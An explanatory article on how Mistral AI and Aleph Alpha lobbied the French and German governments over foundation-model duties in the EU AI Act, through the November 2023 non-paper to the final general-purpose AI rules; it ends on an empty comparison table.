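# Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha: two European AI companies, their lobbying on the EU AI Act, and what became of them

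## Two start-ups and a draft law, 2019 to mid-2023

Mistral AI of Paris and Aleph Alpha of Heidelberg set out to build large AI models in Europe when nearly all the leading ones came from the United States. In 2023 each company pressed its own government to keep binding duties on such models out of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. France, Germany and Italy took that position in a joint paper in November 2023, and the final negotiations nearly failed because of it. The Act passed with some duties on models. Mistral kept growing. Aleph Alpha stopped trying to build the strongest models and later agreed to merge with Cohere, a Canadian AI company.

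The dispute was over foundation models, which are large AI models that developers train on broad data and others can adapt to many uses. The model behind ChatGPT is one. The final Act calls them general-purpose AI (GPAI) models. In early 2023, both companies hoped to build a frontier model, meaning one that competes with the most capable models of its time.

### A law about uses

The first draft of the AI Act, the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2021), dealt with particular uses of AI rather than foundation models and sorted those uses into four levels of risk. The Commission wanted to ban uses in the top level, such as social scoring by public authorities. High-risk uses, for instance in border control or the courts, would stay legal, but a system would have to pass a conformity assessment before it went on sale.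 Chatbots came under limited risk, as Pingen (2021) explained in the law journal eucrim, and their makers would have to do little more than tell people that they were talking to a machine. The rules would not cover spam filters and similar systems.

This works well enough when a product has one purpose, but ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, has many. The same model can write a birthday poem, summarise a case file for a judge or sit inside another company's hiring software, and under the 2021 draft regulators could not classify it until somebody had picked a use. The draft also put the heavy duties on whoever built the high-risk product. A small firm that built one on OpenAI's model would have to vouch for the whole system, although it had not chosen the training data and could not look inside the model. Members of the European Parliament said their main reason for regulating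 the models too was that downstream firms lacked both control over how a foundation model was made and the bargaining power to get it.

To turn its answer into law, Parliament needed the agreement of the Council, where ministers of the member states sit. Under this procedure, each institution settles its own amendments to the Commission's draft. Their negotiators then meet in private with the Commission to work out a single text, which Parliament and the Council must both approve. These meetings, called trilogues, are the last stage of the process, as the legal blog Inside Privacy (2023) described it. The Council had settled its negotiating position in December 2022, days after ChatGPT appeared, and Parliament's vote in June 2023 allowed talks to begin, according to the National Law Review's *European Parliament Agrees on Position on the AI Act* (2023).

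To pass in the Council, a text needs the support of 55% of the member states, representing 65% of the EU's population, so four states can block it if they include enough of the large ones. A company that dislikes a draft from Brussels therefore has good reason to lobby its own country's minister first.

### What Parliament wanted from model developers

Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, a count that KEI's *New EU AI legislation* gives alongside the committee's draft wording. The duties for foundation models stand in Article 28b of the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023). Before releasing a model, its provider would have to:

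- identify and reduce the reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law, and write down the risks that remained;
- train only on datasets under proper governance, which meant checking whether the sources were suitable and looking for bias;
- test the model extensively, with independent experts taking part in the evaluation, so that it kept "appropriate levels" of performance, predictability, safety and cybersecurity throughout its life (the same item covers interpretability, or how well people can understand the model's workings, and corrigibility, or how readily they can correct it);
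- use applicable standards to save energy, once such standards existed, and make consumption measurable;
- write technical documentation and instructions from which firms downstream could meet their own duties, and keep the documentation available to authorities for ten years;
- run a quality management system;
- register the model in an EU database.

Providers of generative models, which produce text, images, audio or video, also had to tell people they were dealing with an AI system, build in safeguards against unlawful content, and publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their use of copyrighted training data. The summary requirement drew the loudest complaints. KEI, an intellectual property campaign group, favoured the transparency but conceded that developers who scrape vast amounts of the web may find it very hard to say which works they have collected.

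This list is long, but it is milder than it looks. Parliament stated in its recitals (the reasons that precede the articles) that it was not treating foundation models as high-risk systems. It also admitted there that outside auditing methods were still immature, so developers would do much of the assessing themselves. But a start-up could not budget for compliance, because the standards that would define "appropriate levels" of predictability did not yet exist. Article 28b also had no size threshold. Parliament's text defined "large training runs", but the duties did not use that definition, so a modest Aleph Alpha model would have faced the same list as GPT-4.

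### Aleph Alpha

Jonas Andrulis and Samuel Weinbach founded Aleph Alpha in 2019. They raised €5.3 million in November 2020 and another €23 million in July 2021. UVC Partners' *Aleph Alpha secures €23 Million Series A funding* (2021), which announced the second round, already contains the company's pitch to offer models like OpenAI's GPT-3, trained on computers inside the EU, to governments and companies that wanted to keep control of their data. This is now called sovereign AI, meaning AI that a state or company can run under its own legal and technical control, without depending on foreign suppliers.

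Aleph Alpha released its Luminous models in April 2022. They took in text and images and worked in five languages. Customers used them through an API, which lets one program send requests to another. The company did not publish the weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that are needed to run it. For *Luminous Performance Benchmarks*, Aleph Alpha used a public testing tool to run the three Luminous models and OpenAI's davinci, the largest version of GPT-3, through 16 standard tests of reading, reasoning and factual recall. It added scores for two other large models from earlier runs of the same tool.

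| Model | Developer | Parameters (billions) | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Luminous-base | Aleph Alpha | 13 | 47.6 |
| Luminous-extended | Aleph Alpha | 30 | 51.1 |
| Luminous-supreme | Aleph Alpha | 70 | 53.4 |
| davinci | OpenAI | 175 | 53.7 |
| OPT | Meta | 175 | 52.2 |
| BLOOM | BigScience | 176 | 49.3 |

On a wider set of 28 tests, Luminous-supreme scored slightly higher than davinci, 49.3 to 48.7. Matching a model two and a half times its size was an achievement. Aleph Alpha's February 2023 press release, *Luminous* (2023), put Luminous on a par with the world's leading language models, but these results do not support that claim. OpenAI had released davinci in 2020, and the technology news site The Decoder pointed out that Google's PaLM had beaten davinci on almost every benchmark by April 2022. The Decoder also credited Aleph Alpha with the strongest model built in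 Europe. In the same press release, the company promised a 300-billion-parameter successor, Luminous-World, before the end of 2023.

Unusually for a start-up, Aleph Alpha had its own data centre, alpha ONE. The Decoder reported that it had 512 Nvidia A100 chips. TOP500's *Aleph Alpha* page lists the machine as the world's 72nd fastest supercomputer in June 2022 and the 88th fastest a year later.

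Aleph Alpha's customers were mostly public bodies and established firms. In October 2022, Heidelberg began using Lumi, a Luminous-based assistant that answered citizens' questions from the city's documents and cited a source for each answer. The state of Baden-Württemberg began testing F13, an assistant for its civil servants, around the start of 2023, judging by the dates on Aleph Alpha's press page. In June 2023, the American manufacturer Hewlett Packard Enterprise (2023) chose Luminous as the first model for its private-cloud AI service. Bergen (2024), in *This German startup is Europe’s best hope for developing AI advancement*, reported that Aleph Alpha had projected €5.9 million in sales for 2023 but took in just under €1 million.

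### Mistral AI

Mistral was a much younger company with much more money. Arthur Mensch, from Google's DeepMind, and Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, from Meta, founded it in April 2023. According to Mistral AI's own chronology, the first employee arrived on 5 June and the seed round followed on 13 June, one day before Parliament voted on Article 28b. The round raised €105 million, nearly four times what Aleph Alpha had raised in its first two rounds. Bloomberg's *France’s Mistral AI Raises $113 Million in Big EU Startup Debut* (2023) names the American firm Lightspeed as lead investor. It also lists the French billionaires Xavier Niel and Rodolphe Saadé and the former Google chief Eric Schmidt as investors.

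Mistral had no product, and investors backed it on its founders' record, since very few people had trained a model of this size. Lample and Lacroix had led the work on Llama, Meta's language model. Mensch was a lead author on Chinchilla, a DeepMind model that beat an earlier DeepMind model on a standard knowledge test with a quarter of the parameters. Smith and Lewin (2023), in *See the pitch memo that raised €105m for four-week-old startup Mistral*, published the document the founders had shown investors.

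In that document, which also circulates as Mistral AI's *mistral.ai strategic memo* (2024), the founders described an emerging oligopoly in which a handful of American companies trained the models, kept them secret, rented out access and would capture most of the new industry's value. They wrote that OpenAI seemed to want "hegemonic" control of the market. Mistral would instead publish capable models under a permissive licence to attract developers and researchers, then sell to European businesses that did not want to send sensitive data to a black box in another jurisdiction. The founders planned to rent 1,536 of Nvidia's H100 chips from September 2023, three times the number in alpha ONE and a generation newer. They expected to need another 200 million in 2024 to train models beyond GPT-4. The list of the founding team includes Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs.

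Mistral AI released its first model, Mistral 7B, on 27 September 2023, well ahead of the early-2024 date it had given in June. The company reported in *Bringing open AI models to the frontier* (2023) that the model, which has about seven billion parameters, beat every open model with up to 13 billion on standard English and coding tests. The release was open-weights, meaning that anyone could download, run and change the trained parameters for any purpose. The model had no moderation mechanism, as TechSpot's *OpenAI competitor Mistral brings open-source language models back to the forefront* noted.

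### What each stood to lose

For Aleph Alpha, Article 28b was mainly a question of cost. The company knew its customers and kept control of its models, so it could correct or withdraw them. A city or a ministry would probably have asked for much of the paperwork anyway. In April 2023 Aleph Alpha had added a function that traces an answer back to its sources, and it sold this kind of transparency as the reason to prefer Luminous to an American model. Strict duties could arguably even have helped it by forcing OpenAI to open its files. But Aleph Alpha had around 60 employees at the end of 2023, and risk assessments, outside experts and a quality management system would have cost a firm that size a far larger share of its budget than they would have cost OpenAI. Because Aleph Alpha also built finished applications such as Lumi, it might have had to comply once for the model and again for the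 system.

Mistral faced a different difficulty. Parliament's exemption for most free and open-source AI components expressly excluded foundation models, and Article 28b applied to a model whether its provider sold it or gave it away. An open developer could check the data, run the tests and write the documentation as well as any other developer, because those duties ended when the model was released. Mistral's founders had themselves promised investors that they would release models in stages and let outside testers look for bad behaviour first. But a provider also had to train in safeguards against unlawful content and ensure appropriate safety throughout the model's life. Once the weights are on the internet, the developer cannot recall them, does not know who is running them, and cannot stop a user from removing the safeguards with further training.

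Mistral regarded this as a strength. In its September post, it argued that application developers should set their own guardrails and editorial tone, and that open models are safer because public institutions can inspect them for flaws. The inspection argument is fair, but it does not address misuse by the person who downloads the model, and a regulator who wants somebody to be responsible for that can turn only to the original developer. The open-source objection also did not cover Mistral's whole business, because the memo reserved "the strongest and most specialised models" for negotiated access, where Mistral's position would be close to Aleph Alpha's.

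### Why the governments cared

Even before ChatGPT, Germany had begun to treat Aleph Alpha as a national champion, a company that a government favours as its country's contender in a strategic industry. Anna Christmann, the economy ministry's commissioner for the digital economy and start-ups, formally opened alpha ONE in September 2022, and Aleph Alpha's *Alpha ONE opens* (2022) presents the machine as infrastructure for federal, state and local government. German ministries and manufacturers were reluctant to send some of their data abroad, often for legal reasons, and they wanted at least one domestic supplier if AI was going to spread through the whole economy. That need became urgent after ChatGPT, and there were few candidates. Chancellor Olaf Scholz met Andrulis frequently, and the economy minister, Robert Habeck, appeared with him to promote "AI made in Europe". Ludwig Ensthaler,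 the company's first investor, told Bergen that the attention "needed a target" and that Aleph Alpha was it.

The French state invested in Mistral from the start. *Mistral AI* (Baker, 2023) lists Bpifrance, the public investment bank, among the seed investors. In their memo, the founders described what a government might hope to gain from investing. They called the lack of a serious European contender a "major geopolitical issue", warned that data sent to American providers could fall under American law, and offered to bring home researchers whom American companies had hired away. They also planned to bring "institutions and states" into the next funding round. In an interview quoted by Contrary Research, Mensch later described the aim as a European champion "with a global vocation".

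Both companies offered only partial independence from the United States. Alpha ONE ran on Nvidia chips in a machine that Hewlett Packard Enterprise had helped build, and an American fund led Mistral's first round. Still, a model controlled by a French or German company is less exposed to decisions in Washington or San Francisco than one rented from an American company, and a government could reasonably think that worth paying for. The harder problem was that the same governments were about to negotiate the rules. In June 2023 Mensch told the Financial Times, according to PYMNTS's *Month-Old AI Startup Mistral Raises $113 Million*, that Europe had to act on AI "both as a regulator, as a customer and an investor". As the trilogues started, France was already an investor in Mistral, German public authorities were already customers of Aleph Alpha, and both countries had a vote in the Council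 on the rules the two companies would have to follow.

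## The lobbying in Paris and Berlin, June to November 2023

### The open letter

In June, Mistral's three founders signed the *Open letter to the representatives of the European Commission* (2023), in which about 150 executives, investors and academics asked the EU institutions to revise the version of the AI Act that Parliament had just adopted. They objected that it would regulate foundation models heavily "regardless of their use cases", and predicted that the costs and liability would drive innovative companies abroad and investors away from European models. The chief executives of Siemens, Renault and Deutsche Telekom and Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, also signed.

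The letter was milder than the lobbying that followed. Its signatories accepted that a duty of care in model development and safety tests before release were "requirements that must be enforced", both of which fall on the model's developer. But they objected to fixing the details in a statute. They wanted the law to state broad principles and an expert EU body to turn these into rules, which it could change as the technology changed. Signing the letter therefore did not mean wanting models left unregulated. Philipp Hacker, a law professor who signed, told a Science Media Center (2023) briefing in December that from the start he had personally opposed the three governments' stand against binding rules, and that self-regulation would not work.

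At least five signatories of the letter had ties to Mistral, but only three of those ties were apparent from the list of signatories. Cédric O, the former French digital minister, started the letter with René Obermann, the chairman of Airbus, and Jeannette zu Fürstenberg of the venture fund La Famiglia, according to *Byte by byte*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors lobbying in Brussels. O signed only as a former secretary of state, although he was by then a co-founder and shareholder of Mistral. Jean-Charles Samuelian-Werve signed as head of the company Alan. He was also a co-founding adviser to Mistral and sat on its board when Fortune's *Mistral’s secret powerbroker keeps Europe’s AI hopes alive* (2025) profiled him.

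Nobody from Aleph Alpha signed, but the company was a member of the German AI Association, whose chief executive and chairman both signed.

### Cédric O and the French campaign

O had advised President Macron and the prime minister on the digital economy from 2017, and served as secretary of state for digital affairs from March 2019 to May 2022. Two months after leaving, he founded a consultancy called Nopeunteo and was its sole shareholder, according to Electron Libre's *The HATVP is investigating a case against Cédric O* (2024). He became a co-founder and shareholder of Mistral through Nopeunteo in April 2023, and advised the company on public affairs until February 2024. Those details come from the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 45* (2026), the transcript of a 13 May 2026 hearing where O testified under oath to a committee of inquiry into France's digital dependence.

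Mistral gained access to senior officials very quickly. Mensch, also under oath, gave the founding date as 28 April 2023 in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 42* (2026). Just over two months later, around early July, Mistral's representatives met Roberto Viola, who ran the Commission department responsible for the AI Act, to discuss generative AI. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) reported the meeting in a second investigation, which drew on work by the French group Observatoire des Multinationales and the German group LobbyControl. Mistral opened a lobbying office in Brussels over the summer, with O in charge of EU relations, according to Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act*. The company had about 20 employees.

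In Paris, Macron invited Mistral and another AI start-up, Dust, to dinner at the Élysée. Dust's founder, Stanislas Polu, wrote afterwards that for the first time he had said something one week and heard the state's highest authority announce a measure based on it the next. Corporate Europe Observatory treats this as a sign that the dinner shaped France's position on the AI Act. It may have, but Polu did not work for Mistral, and he does not identify the measure in the words the group quotes, so it could as easily have concerned money for start-ups.

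O and Mensch also both sat on the generative AI committee that Prime Minister Élisabeth Borne had set up to advise the government, alongside members from Meta, Google, Renault and Dassault Systèmes. It was natural for the government to seek advice from people who build large language models, and France had few of them. But this gave Mistral, a small company, two seats on a body advising a government that was negotiating Mistral's obligations under the AI Act.

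It is disputed whether O was allowed to do all this. French ministers who move to the private sector need an opinion from the HATVP, the country's authority for transparency in public life. It issued its opinion on O, *Délibération n° 2022-189 du 14 juin 2022* (2022), a month after he left office. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, the authority forbade him to lobby his former colleagues in government or to own shares in technology companies. The lobbying ban would not cover the Commission, though it might cover French ministers. The group credits O with an "outsized role" in forming France's position but names no meeting at which he lobbied a former colleague. It is unclear whether the ban allowed him to sit on Borne's committee.

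O's stake in Mistral looks like a breach of the ban, if the ban was as broad as Corporate Europe Observatory describes. Yet a member of the Assemblée nationale's law committee later told the HATVP that some of its decisions could seem too permissive. The member's example was an unnamed former digital minister who had become a shareholder in a well-known French AI company and its lobbyist in Brussels. That complaint makes sense only if the authority had approved at least part of the arrangement. In June 2024 the HATVP confirmed to Electron Libre that it had opened a file on O. Corporate Europe Observatory put his reported gain on the shares at €23 million without saying whether he had sold any, so the gain may have been only on paper.

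Critics also quote O against himself. In 2022, still in office, he told a technology conference in New York that "we need more regulation" and that he would accept different rules in the EU and the United States as the price. A year later he wrote that the foundation-model provisions were "counterproductive" and amounted to a ban on European language models. (In July 2023, according to a column in The Irish Times, *Will regulation help or hinder AI innovation in Europe?* (2023), Mistral itself was saying that it intended to comply fully with the coming Act.)

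At the 2026 hearing, Cyrielle Chatelain, the inquiry's rapporteur, asked O about his apparent change of position, and he answered that his positions had not moved "one iota". He said that he had closed the negotiations on two earlier digital laws as minister, but that the parts of the AI Act he criticised in public entered the text only in September 2023. That date is too late for Article 28b, which Parliament adopted in June and which his own letter attacked the same month. The date is closer for the extra tier of duties on the most powerful models, which negotiators were considering by October and which he criticised at length in the hearing.

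His defence is better on substance. In 2022 the Commission's draft dealt with uses of AI, and O told the committee that this original version was very balanced. He also said he regretted the recent delay to the Act's high-risk rules, including those protecting children, although they would apply to the educational AI company he now runs. A person can consistently want strict rules for uses and none for models, but by 2023 O had a financial interest in that distinction. Chatelain made this point when she remarked that people do not speak in quite the same way for the state as for a company. The committee did not ask him about the HATVP's limits or what his shares were worth.

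### Twelve meetings in Berlin

Aleph Alpha's founder, Jonas Andrulis, made much of the company's case himself; it had no former minister. In the *Schriftliche Stellungnahme von Jonas Andrulis*, a written statement for a hearing of the Bundestag's digital committee on 24 May 2023, he quoted the draft Article 28b and asked how a small company was supposed to comply. To identify risks to health, the environment and the rule of law, he argued, it would need to hire or buy expertise in medicine, environmental protection and constitutional law, at a cost nobody could predict. American corporations, he said, had enough lawyers to satisfy any such demand. He estimated that Aleph Alpha had raised about a thousandth of what OpenAI had. He added that the draft was already costing him money, because customers were anticipating its vague terms in contract negotiations.

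LobbyControl counted 12 meetings from June to November between Aleph Alpha and German ministers or state secretaries, including Chancellor Scholz, Economy Minister Habeck and Digital Minister Wissing. In August, Andrulis was a guest at the cabinet's retreat at Meseberg, where he met the whole government. LobbyControl also obtained papers in which the company insisted that the law should regulate applications of AI models, not the models themselves. The German government later argued the same.

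Aleph Alpha registered as a lobbyist on 17 August 2023. In the Bundestag's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2023), it named the AI Act as a target of its work and listed five employees who lobbied directly. It also reported 51 to 60 people working on lobbying, which must be a mistake, since that was roughly its entire staff. It gave no spending figure, saying it had not yet completed a financial year, although it had existed since 2019. A later version of the entry, *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2025), lists lobbying spending of between €30,001 and €40,000 for 2023 and staffing equal to 0.35 of a full-time post.

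That is a tiny budget for so many senior meetings. For comparison, Corporate Europe Observatory put the technology industry's yearly spending on EU lobbying at €113 million. The ministers probably wanted the meetings as much as the company did. Corporate Europe Observatory quotes an internal memo of April 2023 in which officials in Habeck's ministry recommended making the ministry "visible" in AI because of all the media coverage, and a photograph with Andrulis was one way to do that.

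LobbyControl's count does not show what the 12 meetings were about, and Aleph Alpha had plenty of other business with the state, which was a customer. SAP, Siemens and the business forum of Scholz's own party also sent the chancellery and two ministries a joint letter warning against overregulation, according to Eulerpool's *Critical Two Weeks*. The papers show that Aleph Alpha asked for the position Germany took, but they cannot show that Germany would have taken a different one without the company.

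The public record is more detailed for the German campaign than for the French one. Aleph Alpha's lobbyists, their stated targets and their budget are public, and LobbyControl could count meetings. For Paris, Corporate Europe Observatory reports a dinner and two committee seats but doesn't give a number of contacts with ministers.

### Applications, not models

Both companies made the same argument, and Mensch put it most plainly. On 4 October he told an audience that a language model is "almost a programming language", and that people can write malware in a programming language too (Sifted, *It is up to developers — not builders — to make AI safe*, 2023). In November he made the point more sharply in a statement that Willison (2023) reproduced on his blog: "We cannot regulate an engine devoid of usage." He added that governments ban malware but do not regulate the C language in which someone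 wrote it.

The argument was roughly that a model has no purpose until somebody builds it into a product, and that the harm depends on the product. The Commission's original draft already put duties on high-risk products. On this view, the firm that builds a hiring tool, for example, knows who will use it and what can go wrong, so it is best placed to test the tool and install filters. Duties on the model would apply whatever the use and would burden small developers most. O told the committee in 2026 that a French weather service model for studying clouds would face the same rules as one for children's toys, merely because training it had taken a lot of computing power.

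Mistral had just acted on this view. Its first model would explain in detail how to make a bomb, while Meta's and OpenAI's models refused. Mensch said this "was not a mistake". He said the safest method was to build a model that could answer anything and then instruct it what not to answer, and that responsibility for those instructions lay "with the application maker". Andrulis made a similar argument in November. According to Eulerpool, developers such as Aleph Alpha maintained that safety filters were possible only at the application level. Eulerpool also quotes his warning at a Handelsblatt conference that the Act could turn out "existential for us".

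The problem, which had already moved Parliament to act, is that the application maker did not build the model. If a small firm finds that its hiring tool marks down women, it can add a filter, but it cannot retrain GPT-4. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, made this case at length in *Protect the EU AI Act* (2023) during the final negotiations. It argued that choices about data and design determine much of a model's safety before any customer uses it, and that nobody can test properly for cybersecurity or predictability at the product level alone. One flaw in a popular model would also reach thousands of products.

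The comparison with C is weak for the same reason. A programmer who wants malware has to write it, and C provides no knowledge of how to do so, whereas Mistral 7B supplied the bomb instructions itself. In 2026, O made another comparison, saying that the law regulates hitting people, not hammers. Chatelain replied that a hammer does not decide where to strike.

Mensch answered that developers like Mistral should give their customers tools for building guardrails. In a podcast interview summarised on TubeGraph, he also argued that strict rules for applications would create "second order pressure" on models, since firms liable for their products will demand models they can control. Open weights help with this, because a firm that downloads Mistral 7B can test it as much as it likes and retrain it to remove some faults, though it cannot inspect the original training data. Aleph Alpha's source-tracing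 function offered something comparable.

This works if the customer can refuse the deal. A large bank can demand documents from Mistral or Aleph Alpha, but a ten-person firm renting a model from OpenAI has to accept the terms it is offered. The exemption that the two start-ups wanted would have covered OpenAI as well. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *Tiered based regulation of AI foundation models to support SME innovation* welcomed lighter rules for start-ups that build models, but called for binding rules for the dominant providers, which would otherwise push the work of compliance onto their customers. DIGITALEUROPE (2023), writing with other industry associations, warned that a firm with 50 employees could pay well over €300,000 to bring a single AI product to market. This figure was used against the Act, but it fits awkwardly with the start-ups' case because it is the cost of the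 rules on products, which "applications, not models" would have left in place.

Andrulis had conceded much of this. In his May statement he wrote that companies using generative AI, above all for high-risk purposes, could meet their responsibilities only if the provider was transparent about its methods and they could inspect and shape the environment in which the model ran. He said regulation of foundation models should aim at responsible and safe use. He objected more to the breadth of Article 28b, which included environmental and copyright provisions, than to having any duty at all. A short, binding rule on models that required disclosure to customers would have given those customers much of what he said they needed.

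### Working together, or only in parallel

The two start-ups wanted the same exemption in the same months, but neither of Corporate Europe Observatory's investigations reports a meeting between them or a joint text that would suggest they planned it together. Both investigations are hostile to the companies and draw on lobbying papers and official documents. Mistral's founders signed only one collective document, and nobody from Aleph Alpha signed it.

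They did not need to coordinate to make the same argument, because others were already making it. Microsoft had urged the Commission in March 2023, before Mistral existed, to regulate "the risk of the applications and not … the technology", according to minutes that Corporate Europe Observatory obtained. OpenAI had said much the same before it released ChatGPT. This is hard to reconcile with Andrulis's claim that rich foreign corporations were calling for strong regulation. Some did so in public, but Microsoft and Google were also sending governments detailed edits to weaken Article 28b. The shared argument also explains why critics later suspected Mistral of fronting for Microsoft. *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act* (Bertuzzi, 2024) reported that the two companies were negotiating a partnership while Mistral lobbied.

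The coordination on record was among industry federations and governments. On 17 November, Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) reported a joint letter from the BDI and MEDEF, the main industry federations of Germany and France, opposing stricter rules for the most powerful models. MEDEF's president had signed the June letter. The governments had begun to align in October, when French, German and Italian officials met representatives of the technology industry to discuss cooperation on AI. Habeck afterwards called for "innovation-friendly regulation on AI, including general purpose AI". On 9 November, at a technical meeting in Brussels, the three countries opposed any rules for foundation models, and Parliament's negotiators reportedly ended the session two hours early. Tech Policy Press' *Will disagreement over foundation models put the EU AI Act at risk?* described the three countries' position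 as a sudden U-turn under pressure from national AI companies.

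## The joint paper and the final law, November 2023 to 2024

### How the talks broke down

By the time France, Germany and Italy objected, Parliament had given up much of Article 28b. At a trilogue on 24 October 2023, its negotiators moved towards a two-tier approach, with basic duties for all foundation models and stricter ones for the most powerful. Spain, which held the Council's rotating presidency and negotiated for the member states, circulated a draft on 5 November. According to Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023), the draft would have required every provider to document what its models could and could not do and show that it complied with copyright law. Providers of the most powerful models would also have had to register them, assess their systemic risks (dangers on the scale of a whole market or society) and undergo audits. The Council still wanted the Commission to define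 "most powerful" within 18 months of the Act's entry into force, while Parliament wanted the definition in the law itself.

Paris and Berlin opposed the upper tier even though it would have applied mostly to American companies. Mistral had told its investors that it would train models beyond GPT-4, and Aleph Alpha had promised a far larger successor to Luminous. If either company had succeeded, it might have ended up in the upper tier too.

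The three governments' objection on 9 November left Spain without a clear mandate, and Parliament's whole team left the room, Table.Media reported. (Accounts differ on whether this happened that day or the next.) One of those who left, Kai Zenner, an adviser to the German MEP Axel Voss, said in IAPP's *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure* that he would have put the Act's chances that day at "maybe 0% or 10%". Within a week he thought the odds were even. The negotiators had little time, because Parliament faced elections in June 2024 and the last trilogue of the year was due on 6 December. They also had to settle two other disputes, over police use of remote biometric identification and how much enforcement to centralise in Brussels.

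Germany still wanted some rules. On 15 November Anna Christmann, the economy ministry official who had opened Aleph Alpha's data centre, answered questions in the Bundestag's digital committee. According to the *Protokollauszug der 49. Sitzung* (2023), she said Berlin wanted to separate the development of models from their application and to limit the rules on development to transparency and basic information. She noted that Parliament also wanted transparency rules.

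### The non-paper

Three days later, Italy, France and Germany set out their alternative in *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act*, a non-paper, which is a position document that governments circulate without formal status. They supported a comprehensive AI Act but wanted it to regulate applications, as the two start-ups had argued. For foundation models, they opposed "un-tested norms" and proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" instead.

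Under this scheme, each developer would have to publish a model card, a document describing a model's purpose, abilities, limits and testing. The governments said it might include, for example, the number of parameters, the intended use, the results of bias studies, and red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. An AI governance body could help write guidelines and check the cards. Companies could report a developer that broke the code, and the body would publish suspected violations.

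No sanctions would apply at first. If the authority saw repeated breaches of the transparency requirements during an observation period, and the developers did not correct them, a sanction system "could then be set up" after an analysis and an impact assessment. The governments also opposed the two-tier approach.

"Mandatory self-regulation" is close to a contradiction, and the governments did little to resolve it. They called the model card the mandatory element but did not explain what would happen to a developer who refused to write one. Publicizing a refusal might have swayed Aleph Alpha, which marketed itself to ministries as trustworthy, but would probably have had less effect on a large foreign provider whose customers had few alternatives. Sanctions would presumably have needed a new law, and the AI Act had already taken two and a half years.

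There was still a reasonable case for waiting until standards for testing models existed. A model card with bias studies and red-teaming results would also have given downstream firms some of the information they lacked. But the governments left out copyright and energy use, both of which Andrulis had complained about in May.

### The replies

"This is a declaration of war," an unnamed Parliament official said in Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023). Voss replied that Parliament could not accept the proposal, and that even minimum standards for self-regulation would have to cover transparency, cybersecurity and information duties, according to Meyer's *Europe’s quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt* (2023). Parliament wanted the Act to require those same things. The two sides were therefore closer in substance than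 the language suggested, at least for ordinary models, but they were divided over whether the duties would be enforceable.

The three countries have nearly half of the EU's population, so they needed only one more state to block the Act in the Council. Spain said it appreciated their contribution and would keep working towards an agreement.

In AI4People's *Urging the Approval of the EU AI Act* (2023), the philosopher Luciano Floridi and other academics told Macron, Meloni and Scholz that codes of conduct reward the companies that spend least on them. They also argued that self-regulation would leave companies unsure which products they could sell, since legislators might have to fill gaps in the rules later. A separate group of AI experts wrote to the German government on 28 November, warning that a weakened or failed Act would be "a historic failure", according to Jascha Bareis's *BigTech’s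 Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (2023) on Verfassungsblog. Bareis repeated the objection that downstream firms would bear the costs. He also counted Aleph Alpha and Mistral as "BigTech", although they had fewer than 100 employees between them.

Philipp Hacker, the law professor who had signed the June open letter, raised the simpler objection that a company can leave a voluntary scheme. He told the Science Media Center briefing that Elon Musk had pulled Twitter out of one, and that regulators have no power over a company once it has left.

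Industry mostly backed the governments, but with reservations. Bitkom, the German digital industry association, supported the non-paper and argued that a model's size is not a measure of its risk. The German AI Association (2023), to which Aleph Alpha belonged, agreed with the governments and criticised tiers based on computing power. But it also asked for a defined list of minimum requirements for model developers, because many of its 400 members built products on other companies' models and feared liability for faults they could not see.

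### The December deal

The Commission offered a compromise on 19 November, the day after the non-paper. It replaced "foundation model" with "general-purpose AI model" and adopted the governments' proposal for model cards, but it kept the stricter tier and proposed using computing power to decide which models belonged in it. Taylor Wessing noted that the text contained no sanctions. Negotiators made no progress on it on 27 November, according to Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*, and Spain proposed another text the next day.

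The final trilogue opened on 6 December and took about 36 hours of negotiation. The parties appear to have settled the rules for models early. IAPP's *Fate of EU AI Act faces critical moment in trilogue negotiations* reported that by the last hours they were arguing about law enforcement. Hacker said during the talks that the three governments' opposition to binding rules had apparently failed.

Under Article 53 of the adopted Act, every provider of a general-purpose model must:

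- keep technical documentation for the authorities;
- give downstream firms the information they need to understand the model and meet their own duties;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content used for training.

Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties. According to the European Commission's *Article 53* page, a provider must publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and use to qualify, under a licence that lets anyone use, modify and distribute the model. The copyright duties still apply, and models with systemic risk get no exemption. The exemption helped Mistral considerably, since Parliament's June text had denied foundation models any open-source exemption. Aleph Alpha did not benefit because it had kept the Luminous weights private.

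Article 51 sets the criteria for the upper tier. The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps, to train it. Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V* explains that the Commission can also designate a smaller model based, for instance, on its number of users or its autonomy, and that the provider can ask the Commission to reconsider. Article 55 adds four duties, which Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) lists: to evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing; to assess and reduce systemic risks; to monitor and report serious incidents; and to protect the model against cyberattack.

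The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and the duties for general-purpose models applied from 2 August 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*. The text that the European Parliament and the Council adopted delayed the Commission's enforcement powers until 2 August 2026, when it could begin fining providers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever was higher. This gave the governments the period without sanctions they had asked for, though with a fixed end. Models already on the market in August 2025 had until August 2027 to comply. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that companies had until August 2026 to comply, which is legally wrong but close to the practical effect for new models.

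| | Parliament, June 2023 | Non-paper, November 2023 | Final Act, 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
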